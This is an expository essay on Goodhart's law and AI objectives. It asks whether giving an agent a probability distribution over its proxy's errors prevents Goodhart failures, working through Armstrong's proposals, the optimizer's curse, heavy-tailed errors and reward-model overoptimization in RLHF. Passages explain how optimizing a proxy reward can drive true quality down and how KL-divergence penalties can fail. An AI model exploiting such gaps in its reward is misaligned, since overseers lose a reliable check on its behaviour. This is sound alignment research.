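# Uncertainty about a proxy's errors: does it solve Goodhart failures or only move them?

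## Proxies, Goodhart's law and uncertain objectives

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists everyday cases: people care about education and measure test scores, care about health and count steps, care about welfare and track GDP. In each case, a simple quantity stands in for something more important that is harder to measure. The two may rise together for a while, but under enough pressure they stop doing so. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point in 1975, about British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his wording, which describes a statistical regularity collapsing "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

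The same problem arises when designers give an artificial agent an objective. What people want is too complicated to write down, so the designers write something simpler, and the agent pursues that instead. One proposed remedy is to give the agent a probability distribution over the ways its objective may be wrong. The agent then does what is best on average across those possibilities. Critics reply that designers can write this distribution only if they already know how the simple objective goes wrong, and that with this knowledge they would have had little trouble in the first place.

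### The true objective, the proxy and the error

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for better. The true objective, U, is the utility function the designers want the agent to serve. The proxy, V, is the simpler function they write down, or a machine learns, in place of U. The error, W, is U minus V. *All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) introduces these letters and illustrates them with a nail factory, where U counts true nails and V counts straight pieces of metal. Each useless sliver adds one to V and nothing to U, so W is minus the number of slivers. W stays near zero in a careful workshop, but an agent that takes control of the world's metal production to maximise V drives W down without limit.

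Neth's paper, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, gives a simple numerical example using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. People care about two features of the world, x and y, say happiness and beauty, and U is their sum. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and neither feature can be below zero. Each further unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the unit before. The best feasible state splits the resources evenly, at x = y ≈ 3.32, where U is about 6.64.

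Now suppose that nobody can measure beauty, so the designers settle for V = x. An agent that maximises V will reduce y to zero, because any of the budget used for y could raise x instead. This leaves both x and U at about 4.25. Whether that is a disaster depends on the starting state. U falls from 6 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 if it starts at (2, 2), which leaves people slightly better off than if the agent had done nothing.

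The agent's route matters as well as its endpoint. Suppose the agent raises x alone until the budget runs out, and only then starts to trade y away. Starting from (3, 3), U first climbs from 6 to about 6.58. Starting from (2, 2), it climbs to 6 before it drops back. Anyone who inspected the agent at the peak would have thought V an excellent proxy. The error W in this example is y. While y stays fixed, the error does no harm, because adding the same number to every option doesn't change which one the agent chooses, and the harm begins when the agent's own actions change W.

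A Goodhart failure is a case in which maximising V gives an outcome much worse by U than V predicted, or worse than not optimising. The fall from (3, 3) is a failure of the second kind. The move from (2, 2) is a failure of the first kind, since V predicted a gain of 2.25 and people gained only 0.25. Neth's two "balance conditions" specify when such losses must occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a related distinction between a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and a strong law, under which it is harmful.

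Besides leaving features out, a proxy can include the right features with the wrong weights, as when the designers do not know how much x and y count and just add them up. It can also track a different feature that they believe is correlated with what they want. Neth's main results concern omitted features, but the overall pattern also appears outside toy examples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built a laboratory version with reward models, which are trained networks that score another model's output. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans to supply labels, trained a proxy on those labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxy. Neth compares the resulting curves with the rise and fall in the two-feature case.

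### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four kinds.

Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high error. The top scorer among ten thousand exam candidates is probably able, but was probably also lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of failure as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

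Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the world out of the range in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed its makers designed it for, so a rule relating readings to storm damage fails in the storms where it matters most. The same failure can also occur because the model was always too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a stretch of curve that looked straight.

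In causal Goodhart, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, windmill builders who rely on a map of wind speeds may put up so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind there. A cruder example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve learning and makes the grades unreliable evidence of it.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. In the standard story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

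The kinds often occur together, but describing a proxy's errors in advance requires different knowledge for each. For regressional effects, it may be enough to know how large the noise tends to be. For extremal effects, one needs some idea of what happens in cases nobody has observed yet, and for causal effects, one needs to know how the agent's actions affect the link between measure and goal. With adversaries, one also has to know what they want and what they can do.

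### Putting doubt into the objective

In the happiness and beauty example, the designers might have thought of beauty but not know whether people care about it. They assign probability p to U = x + y and probability 1 − p to U = x. The error W is then y with probability p and zero otherwise. Such a distribution over W is an error model. Because the agent knows V, and U = V + W, an error model is equivalent to a distribution over U.

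The agent then picks the feasible state with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the state's values under each candidate utility function, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. Here that sum is x + py, and calculus gives the agent's choice. The last column shows what people get if they actually care about both features.

| Probability p that beauty matters | x chosen | y chosen | True U, if both matter |
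|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 1/20 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 1/10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 1/2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

An agent that splits its belief evenly recovers most of what is lost by optimizing the proxy alone. If the probability is below one in nineteen, the agent still drives beauty to zero.

The designers may let the agent revise p as evidence comes in. The agent starts with a distribution called the prior and uses Bayes's rule to shift probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the evidence better. How far to trust the result depends on two properties that recur throughout the dispute.

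Realizability is the assumption that the agent gives the true objective non-zero probability. The assumption fails if people also care about a third feature, z, that none of the agent's hypotheses includes. Evidence cannot fix this, because Bayes's rule only redistributes probability among existing hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that the assumption also fails for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than its world and cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it, so the truth lies outside its hypotheses and several theoretical guarantees no longer hold. Realizability is also a weak condition, since it holds in the table at p = 1/20 without helping beauty.

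Estimates are calibrated when nobody can systematically correct them up or down by looking at how earlier ones turned out. For example, a forecaster's 70 per cent forecasts are calibrated if it rains on seven in ten of the days they cover. An agent that values its chosen plans at 10 on average, when they deliver 7 on average, is miscalibrated. Abram Demski (2019) points out in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that Bayesian updating ensures calibration only under assumptions such as realizability. Without them, an agent can update on every observation and keep making the same mistake.

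An agent's ideal belief is the distribution that correctly uses everything anyone involved knows about U, including what the designers know but have never written down. Its encoded belief is the distribution it actually uses. The two may differ because the designers forgot something or because the exact calculation takes too much computation. This distinction comes from the *AISC team report* (2023), by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp. The report swaps the letters, using U for the proxy and V for the truth.

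### Two arguments about the error model

Armstrong defended the remedy in a series of essays from 2018 to 2021. In the earliest, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), he answered people who wanted to give up expected-utility maximisation because of Goodhart's law. He argued that the ordinary method works "as long as we properly account for all our uncertainty and all our knowledge".

1. An agent that maximises V does damage because it treats V as the whole truth about U and ignores what its designers know about V's faults.
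2. The designers can express that knowledge as a probability distribution over W, even when it is as vague as "some of the things on this list matter, and we cannot tell which".
3. Given a distribution that holds everything they know, no choice has a higher expected U than the one that expected-utility maximisation picks. Anyone with a good reason to prefer a more cautious rule can put that reason into the distribution.
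4. Therefore expected-utility maximisation with a properly encoded error model removes Goodhart failures.

The remark about cautious rules comes from Armstrong's later essay *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He concedes that the problem will always remain if the designers miss a key variable. For example, an agent whose target includes only world GDP and human survival will not value happiness, no matter how carefully its designers assign probabilities to those two.

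The objection that uncertainty only moves Goodhart failures appeared early, in the readers' comments under *All I know is Goodhart*. One commenter asked how an AI that knows only the proxy could estimate a distribution for the error, since this seemed to require deeper knowledge of the true utility function that was not part of the proxy. The argument behind the question is as follows.

1. Goodhart failures come from something the designers do not know or cannot write down: how V departs from U in the outcomes that hard optimisation reaches.
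2. An error model prevents a failure only if it gives enough probability to the departure that the agent would otherwise exploit.
3. Nobody can assign that probability sensibly without already knowing a good deal about how V departs from U in those outcomes.
4. Therefore the error model needs the very knowledge whose absence caused the failure, and the problem has only moved.

The same commenter added that if the programmers compute the correction themselves, they must do so for every level of power the agent may reach, since a stronger agent gets further into the region where V is misleading. Another reader doubted that anyone can observe U at all. People can report how beautiful they find a painting, but the report is another measurement of their sense of beauty, so any estimate of W compares one proxy with another. Demski raises a related worry in his essay, that the encoded distribution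 is itself just a better proxy.

Both sides can agree that ignorance causes the failures. They differ over how much knowledge, and what kind, the designers need to prevent them. For the row of the table with p = 1/2, a defender can say that the designers had no idea whether people care about beauty, and the agent still protected most of it. A critic can answer that the designers had thought of beauty, had guessed how it would combine with happiness, and had put the probability that people care about it above one in nineteen.

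Some of the disagreement also turns on the word "solve", which can mean three things.

Solving a Goodhart failure can mean eliminating predictable disappointment, so that the agent's estimate for the action it chooses is not too high on average. A proxy taken at face value fails this test even when it is unbiased for every action, because the highest-scoring action tends to be one whose score is too high.

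Solving a Goodhart failure can mean that the agent makes the best choice given the available knowledge, so that no other action has a higher expected U under the ideal belief. The *AISC team report* describes an agent with ideal beliefs as beating Goodhart's law, meaning that the agent both chooses best in this sense and is not predictably disappointed.

It can instead mean an outcome in the actual world that is good according to U. Armstrong's 2018 essay describes the original problem this way, as the risk of a very bad result according to U. The AISC team grants that an agent with ideal beliefs may still get such a result.

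The table shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose the world is at (3, 3) and all the available evidence supports a probability of one in twenty that people care about beauty. The agent moves to the corner. It expects a value of about 4.25 there and gets 4.25 under either hypothesis, so it is not disappointed, and no other feasible state has a higher expected value. If people don't care about beauty, which has a probability of 19 in 20, they gain 1.25. If they do, they end up 1.75 worse off than if the agent had done nothing, even though its beliefs contained no mistake.

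## What correct beliefs about the error guarantee

An agent with correct beliefs about a proxy's error provably meets the first two of those three standards. The short proof is easier to follow once it is clear how an unbiased proxy can lead to disappointing results.

### Why an unbiased proxy still disappoints

Suppose V is unbiased, meaning that for each fixed action the errors average to zero. Let b be the action with the highest true value and a* the action with the highest score. The *AISC team report* compares b and a* in three steps.

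1. V(a*) is at least V(b), because a* has the highest score.
2. V(b) equals U(b) on average, because V is unbiased for every fixed action and b is one.
3. U(b) is at least U(a*), because b is the best action.

On average, then, V(a*) is at least U(a*), and it is strictly higher if the errors sometimes push another action ahead of b. The lack of bias doesn't carry over to a* because the errors affect which action comes top.

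Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) described this effect for decision analysts. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reprints their illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect it to fall 0.85 short of its estimate. The effect shrinks when the options differ more, because a clearly better option needs less luck to get the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced most of the original figures, which were too low because of a faulty simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the original 0.22, although the analyst finds the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard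 deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

A longer list of options makes the curse worse. If all the options are equally good, the top estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high among ten options, 2.51 among a hundred and 3.24 among a thousand. So an agent that searches more thoroughly gets a less trustworthy winning score. The curse can arise even with a single option if the agent can reject it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that measures a proposed change and keeps it only if the measured effect is positive. If each change does harm of size e and the measurement error has standard deviation e, the error averages zero over all proposals but about 1.53e over those the system keeps.

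### Replacing the score with the expected true value

Unbiasedness concerns the scores an action would get given its true value, but the agent knows the scores and needs to estimate the true value. If v is the full list of scores the proxy assigns, the agent needs f(v, a) = E[U(a) | V = v], the average true value of action a across all the cases in which the proxy would have produced those scores. Computing this requires a prior over true values and a distribution of scores for each possible set of true values. The Bayesian agent then picks the action with the highest f.

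The derivation in the *AISC team report* runs as follows.

1. Take any rule that chooses an action a(v) from the scores alone. Once the scores are given, the choice is fixed, so its average true value over the cases with those scores is f(v, a(v)).
2. Averaging over all possible scores gives E[U(a(V))] = E[f(V, a(V))]. For any such rule, the estimate for the chosen action equals its true value on average.
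3. This includes the rule that picks the highest f, so the Bayesian agent is not predictably disappointed.
4. That rule has the highest f for every list of scores, so no other rule that uses the same scores has a higher expected U.

Selection does no damage here because the estimate already accounts for everything the selection used. In this form the sufficiency claim is a theorem. It requires only that the distribution be correct, so the errors can be large, non-normal, or related to U.

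Statisticians have used versions of this correction for decades. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one the post's author published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates the spread of true values from the whole set of options. *SAGE* (2026) applies the idea to a system that improves prompts for a language model by repeated trial. The changes the system kept appeared to add up to a gain of 29.4 per cent, but the true effects seemed to have a standard deviation of only 1.88 percentage points, compared with a typical measurement error of 3.05. At those values, the correction should shrink a measured effect's distance from the average to about 28 per cent of its original size.

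The experimenters in that case could estimate the size of the error because it was sampling noise, which depended on how much they had tested. But if the error comes from a misspecified objective, such as a V that leaves out beauty, no amount of measuring happiness will show how large it is.

### A familiar action and a strange one

Suppose that the true value of each action is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the score adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. After seeing a score v, the agent gives each candidate value u a weight proportional to exp(−u²/2) × exp(−(v − u)²/(2s²)). The first factor is the prior, and the second is the chance of the error that would turn u into v. Their product is another normal curve, with its peak where u = (v − u)/s². Solving for u gives

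E[U | V = v] = v / (1 + s²).

With s = 1, for instance, the agent should believe half of every score.

If s is the same for every action, all the estimates shrink by the same factor and their ranking doesn't change, so the Bayesian agent picks the same action as a proxy maximiser. With a hundred actions and s = 1, the top score averages about 3.55 and that action's true value averages about 1.77. The proxy maximiser gets half of what it expected, but it has still made the best choice available, so correct beliefs about the error improve only the forecast.

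The choice can change when s differs between actions. For example, a familiar action might have a score of 2 and s = 0.5, while a strange one has a score of 4 and s = 2.

| Belief about the errors | Familiar action looks worth | Strange action looks worth | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error at all | 2 | 4 | strange |
| s = 0.5 for both | 1.6 | 3.2 | strange |
| s = 2 for both | 0.4 | 0.8 | strange |
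| s = 0.5 for the familiar, 2 for the strange (correct) | 1.6 | 0.8 | familiar |

An agent that wrongly assumes s = 0.5 for both actions expects 3.2 from the strange action and gets 0.8 on average, half of what the familiar action would have given. In the third row, an agent that distrusts all its scores equally expects much less but still makes the wrong choice. To choose correctly, it needs to know which actions have the large errors.

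That knowledge can be rough. The agent chooses the familiar action as long as it believes the strange action's standard deviation is above about 1.22, so a designer who guessed 1.5 or 10 would get the same choice as one who knew it was 2. Nobody needs to know whether the strange action is good or bad. Knowing the error model therefore differs from knowing U, which supports the defenders of the sufficiency claim. The critics can reply that somebody still had to recognise the strange action as strange.

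### When a high score is a warning

An agent that can't tell the two kinds of action apart can still get some protection, because the score itself is evidence about the size of the error. Suppose half of all actions are familiar, with s = 0.5, and half are strange, now with s = 5. A score of 4 would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean for a familiar action but unremarkable for a strange one, so it suggests that the action is strange.

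| Score v | Probability that the action is familiar | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.18 |

An agent with correct beliefs would prefer an action that scores 2 to one that scores 4. It needs to know how common strange actions are and how large their errors tend to be to make this choice, but it doesn't need a list of them. A list would help it do better, because it could then look for a high-scoring action among the familiar ones.

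The AI Safety Camp team calculated similar curves for a continuous range of error sizes. In one example in the *AISC team report*, each action's error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation drawn from an exponential distribution. Whether true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 or follow a standard normal distribution, the expected true value peaks at a modest score and then decays towards zero, the average true value across all actions. The report's formula implies a typical standard deviation of about 3.3 while its sample code implies 0.3, but the curve rises and then falls with either value.

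In another example, which the team calls "Goodhart's rollercoaster", the error clusters tightly around −1, 0 or 1. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.4 almost certainly means a true value of 0.4. A score of 0.6 almost certainly means a true value of −0.4 with an error of 1 added. At a score of 1.4, the true value is back at 0.4. The expected true value climbs, drops and climbs again as the score rises, so a higher score can mean a lower true value even when the score isn't extreme. An agent that knows the three clusters can easily find the good scores, but one that only avoids the very highest scores would miss the drop in the middle.

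### Heavy and light tails

How much a very high score reveals about U depends on how fast the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential function of x, as it does for a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if the chance shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, as with power laws, which describe many financial returns. The side of the error distribution that matters for a maximiser is the one where V exceeds U.

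Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain the difference by considering how a high score arises. Suppose a score of 16 is the sum of true value and overestimate. If both have densities proportional to exp(−x²/2), the combination 8 and 8 is e^64 times as likely as 16 and 0, because each further step outwards reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before. A very high score then most likely comes from a mixture of true value and overestimate. But if both densities are proportional to exp(−√x), the combination 16 and 0 is about five times as likely as 8 and 8. A very high score then comes almost entirely from one component, which is the error if the error has the heavier tail.

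They turned this into two results, which reappear as theorems in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Both assume that the error is independent of U. Optimisation means picking an action at random from those that score at least t, then raising t.

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the tail of U is lighter by more than a linear factor, the expected U of the selected action returns to the average of all actions. It may rise at first, but in the limit the agent does no better than if it had ignored the scores.
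- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, and U has a finite average but no upper limit, the expected U grows without bound.

The camp's calculations agree with this. The team gave the true value and the error the same standard deviation and varied the shape of their tails. The expected true value grew indefinitely with the score unless the error had the heavier tail and that tail was at least as heavy as an exponential.

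Thomas and Kwa call the bad case "catastrophic". One reader objected that ending up where one started is hardly a catastrophe. Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant the word as in "catastrophic forgetting", where a network that learns a new task loses an old one entirely. In their technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, they show that independent errors can't make the result worse than the starting point. For any given size of error, keeping only high scores means keeping only high values of U, which can't lower the average of U.

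For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough limit, keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Even a correlation of 0.9 allows discarding only about the bottom half. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Normal errors allow much stricter selection, because the correlation among the top options falls extremely slowly as selection tightens.

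Whether a common safeguard works also depends on the tail. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to score well on a reward model that stands in for human judgement. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed. If the trained model raises the chance of outputs scoring above t to c/t, its average reward rises by about c, but the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. So there are models with a very large average reward, almost no measured drift and no more true value than the original.

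To see which case applied in practice, they examined two open reward models, both small by current standards. They scored 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 texts from a chat model, then ran a targeted search for inputs with extreme rewards. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case, and the search raised the reward only from about 0.33 to 2.24. They concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, though they hadn't searched all possible inputs.

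People can learn this fact about the error without knowing U, because they can sample from the distribution of V. Later methods use it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes one, Best-of-Tails, which estimates the shape of the reward's tail to decide how optimistically to select among candidate answers.

### When the error depends on the true value

The results about tails depend heavily on the assumption that error is independent of quality, which is the weakest part of the model. One reader of Thomas and Kwa's essay gave the example of an expert who rates research proposals. The expert's rating is a good guide to ordinary proposals, but superhuman skill at manipulation could earn a proposal a very high score. The reader did not expect this to behave at all like random noise added to quality. Thomas and Kwa accept that independence is a strong assumption. They chose it to show that proxies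 can fail even when error and quality are unrelated, and they consider failures where the two are linked more important overall.

When a proxy's errors depend on U, light tails do not guarantee that optimising the proxy will keep raising expected U. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, U is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when U lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed at every value of U. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, the proxy would be less accurate, but optimising it would raise expected U without limit. In the example, expected U stays bounded because actions with U above 1 have no error to raise their scores, so nearly all the highest scores come from actions with U between −1 and 1 and large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because among these actions,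 those with higher U need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score, but their conclusion still holds.

The outcome can also be far worse than not optimising. Suppose terrible actions have a huge error that is equally likely to be positive or negative, while all other actions have small errors. The errors still average zero at every value of U, but the highest scores belong to terrible actions. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* uses a similar construction to drive the expected U down without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach the same result even when the error has the same variance at every value of the goal, by varying only the thickness of its tail.

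Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out in full two cases in which the error and the goal are dependent. In the first, they are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. Maximising the proxy then still maximises the goal, whatever their covariance. In the second, the goal is never negative and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small, so maximising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum of zero. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what one would expect if the error and the goal were independent.

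There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually fell as they optimised against a proxy reward model. If the proxy's errors had been light-tailed and independent of true quality, quality should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on true quality, though they allow that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

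None of these examples contradicts the theorem about correct beliefs. Suppose U has variance 1, the overestimate has variance 4 and the covariance between them is −1.5. Then E[U | V = v] = −v/4, so higher scores predict lower value, and an agent that knew the covariance would pick the lowest-scoring action and do well. But the agent cannot learn the covariance from the scores. V is normal with variance 2, just as it would be if U and an independent error each had variance 1. In that case the right estimate is v/2, and the agent should pick the highest-scoring action. The agent can only distinguish the two cases with information about U itself.

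### The belief that the theorem assumes

The proof uses the same probability distribution to compute the agent's estimates and to take the average in "correct on average". If the agent's encoded belief differs from the ideal one, the estimates come from the encoded belief but the results come from the ideal one, so the two sides of the equation may not match. If g is the estimate under the encoded belief and f is the estimate under the ideal belief, the expected disappointment is the average of g − f at the chosen action. The agent chooses the action with the highest g, so it tends to favour actions for which g is too high. Demski's worry that the encoded belief is itself a proxy starts from this tendency.

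It is also unclear what makes a belief ideal. If somebody chose the true values by rolling dice, the ideal belief would be the odds of the dice, and one could check it against many rolls. But what people want is not the result of a repeated draw, so this check isn't available. The *AISC team report* says in a footnote that the team is "still philosophically confused" about what characterises an ideal belief and whether each situation has only one.

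An agent cannot tell from its own calculations that its belief about the error is wrong. If it assumes s = 0.5 for both the familiar and the strange action, it can follow every line of the proof and conclude that its expected disappointment is zero, when under the correct belief it is 2.4.

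## Knowing the error exactly and knowing one fact about it

The relocation objection is simplest when the agent knows the error exactly. Since W is U minus V, anyone who knows both V and W can add them to get U. Designers who could write W into an agent could therefore have written U instead, and would not have needed a proxy.

A reader made this objection in a comment on John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), which argues that alignment researchers should look for mathematical definitions of ideas such as "goal" that hold up under heavy optimisation. Another reader had recommended Armstrong's work to anyone who thinks Goodhart failures are inevitable, because it includes an example in which they are not a big issue. The objector replied that the example requires already knowing the true objective. The objector added in a footnote that, strictly, it requires knowing the proxy and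 how it differs from the true objective, "which is sufficient to recreate the true underlying value function". In the objector's view, finding that function is the hard part, and "close is not good enough".

The arithmetic is right, but Armstrong's method uses a distribution over W, which gives much less information than W itself. The even odds in the happiness and beauty example leave open whether beauty matters at all, so nobody could recreate U from them, but they were enough for the agent to protect most of the beauty.

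A proxy that is only close to the goal can also be good enough. Wentworth points out in the same discussion that if V never differs from U by more than ε, then maximising V leaves U at most 2ε below its maximum, even if nobody knows the error for any particular action. In the worst case, V is ε too low for the best action and ε too high for the action the agent picks. The limit on the error must hold everywhere, including in outcomes nobody has seen. Wentworth thinks real Goodhart problems arise because a proxy is close to the goal in one region but not outside it. The reader he was answering replied that some quantities can't be computed even approximately, and suspected that the value function of a powerful AI is one of them.

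With such a limit, designers could let the agent maximise V without an error model. The harder case is a fact about W that is too weak to make V safe to maximise but might still improve the agent's choice.

### Doubt that changes nothing

*All I know is Goodhart* starts from an agent that knows V and knows only that V may be wrong. Its belief about W is symmetric, meaning that every possible error is as probable as its negative. The agent chooses the policy, or rule for how to act, with the highest expected U, which is the policy's V plus its average W. The average W is zero because each error cancels with its negative. So the agent picks the policy with the highest V, as it would if it had no doubt about V, however large the possible errors are.

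The earlier result that an agent should shrink high scores does not apply here. Like Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional Goodhart, it treats the proxy as the goal plus noise, and it relies on a prior that makes very high true values rare. Armstrong instead adds the error W to the proxy V to get the goal U. W averages zero for any given V, and no separate prior on U pulls the estimate down, so when the proxy score is 4, the goal also averages 4. The symmetric model therefore contains no regression, although Manheim, commenting on the essay, took it to be about regressional Goodhart.

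Someone who is uncertain can be right to act as if they were certain. A discussion of Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) describes a person who doesn't know which of several slot machines pays out and never sees the results. This person maximises expected value by always playing the machine most likely to pay out, just as they would if they were sure of it.

In the nail factory, though, symmetry conflicts with the common knowledge that people don't value useless slivers more than true nails. Suppose the factory makes 100 true nails and 10,000 useless slivers, so V is 10,100, U is 100 and W is −10,000. Reversing the sign of the error gives the mirror-image objective V − W, or 2V − U, which is 20,100 here. Someone with this objective would value each sliver as much as two true nails. As the agent gains power and fills the world with slivers, the mirror-image objective increases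 even faster than V. A symmetric belief gives this objective the same probability as U, and the average of the two is V. Armstrong argues that objectives of this kind don't make sense as candidates for what people want, so W and −W shouldn't be equally probable.

Readers of *The reverse Goodhart problem* argued about whether this asymmetry is real, using a mirror-image proxy, 2U − V, whose errors have the opposite sign to V's. One reader called it cheating to define a proxy in terms of U, since people need proxies because they can't measure U well. The reply, which is correct as algebra, was that the two proxies are symmetric, because V also equals 2U minus the other proxy. Any reason to expect one sign of error rather than the other has to come from knowing what people value and how they choose proxies.

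The mirror image also depends on the units of U. Doubling every value of U doesn't change any choices, but it changes W. In the nail factory, if each true nail counted for two, the mirror-image objective would count only slivers. Designers therefore need to decide how much a unit of V is worth in units of U before they can call any error model symmetric.

### The default beats the maximiser

The default policy is some ordinary way of carrying on, and the V-maximising policy is the one with the highest expected V. Armstrong then gives the agent one more fact, that people do better by U under the default policy than under the V-maximising one. This restricts W as follows.

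1. By U, the default is better than the V-maximising policy.
2. Since U = V + W, the default's V plus its W is greater than the V-maximising policy's V plus its W.
3. Rearranging, W(default) − W(V-maximising) > V(V-maximising) − V(default), where each term is an expected value under that policy.
4. The right-hand side, which Armstrong calls C, cannot be negative, because no policy has a higher V than the V-maximising one. In moving from the default to that policy, people therefore lose more through the error than they gain in V.
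5. The agent discards every candidate W that breaks this inequality and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If a candidate satisfies the inequality, its negative doesn't, so the agent discards at least half of the original probability.
6. The agent now maximises V + W′, where W′ is the average of the remaining candidates. Each of them satisfies the inequality, so W′ does too, and V + W′ is higher for the default than for the V-maximising policy.

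The agent therefore never picks the V-maximising policy. Armstrong concludes that "even that trivial fact dramatically reduces the effect of Goodhart's law", but grants that it isn't enough to lead the agent to a good U. He adds that a more powerful agent can achieve a higher V, which raises C, so the restriction is strongest for the most powerful agents. Designers might get the same effect with a weaker agent by comparing the default with an imaginary policy under which everything goes miraculously well for V.

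People can believe this fact without knowing much about U. In the comments, Armstrong described it as extra information about the kind of things humans care about, since some utility functions don't suffer from Goodhart's law. One reader thought the fact was more general, arguing that people learn a proxy in one environment, and hard optimisation changes that environment until the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Further changes are then effectively random, and random changes tend to harm a world that is already unusually good for the people in it. Another reader thought the starting state mattered little and gave a simpler explanation, that an agent with the wrong goal gains power by taking it from people. None of these arguments needed a list of what people value, which supports the defenders of the sufficiency claim. Armstrong made a similar point to the reader who doubted that anyone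 can observe U directly, writing that even for a sense of beauty, knowing that the measure "can be manipulated in extreme circumstances" is much better than nothing.

But the default isn't better in every Goodhart failure. In the happiness and beauty example, an agent that started at (2, 2) and maximised happiness alone raised U slightly, from 4 to 4.25, when it could have reached 6.64. Suppose its designers know that U = x + ky but don't know the weight k, and they wrongly tell the agent that the default was better. The agent infers that 2 + 2k > 4.25, so k must be above 1.12, though it is really 1. If the agent settles on 1.5, it chooses x = 3 and y ≈ 3.58, and U is about 6.58. The false claim does almost no harm here, because it still makes the agent care about beauty.

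### Another policy with a high score

The inequality compares only two policies, and a capable agent has many more to choose from. One reader of *All I know is Goodhart* objected that the inequality's effect depends on how much we can infer from those two policies' errors about the errors of the others. If W could be any function, we can infer very little. The agent will then choose a very different policy that also gets a very high V in some harmful way, and whose error the inequality doesn't constrain. Armstrong replied, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

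A small example shows what the agent is missing. Suppose there are three policies: the default with V = 0, the best-V policy with V = 10, and a near-best policy with V = 9. Each policy's error is independent and equally likely to be −12, 0 or 12, so the default and best-V policies have nine equally likely pairs of errors. The default beats the best-V policy only if its error is higher by more than 10, as in three of these pairs (default's error first): 0 and −12, 12 and 0, and 12 and −12. Across those three, the default's error averages 8 and the best-V policy's averages −8. The near-best policy's error still averages zero.

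| Policy | Expected U before the fact | After the fact, errors independent | After the fact, near-best policy has the same error as best-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Best-V | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Near-best | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Before it learns the fact, the agent chooses the best-V policy. Afterwards, if it believes the errors are independent, it switches to the near-best policy, giving up one point of V. If it believes the two high-scoring policies have the same error, it chooses the default. The agent learns the same fact in both cases, so it avoids the near-best policy in the second case because of its belief about how the errors are related.

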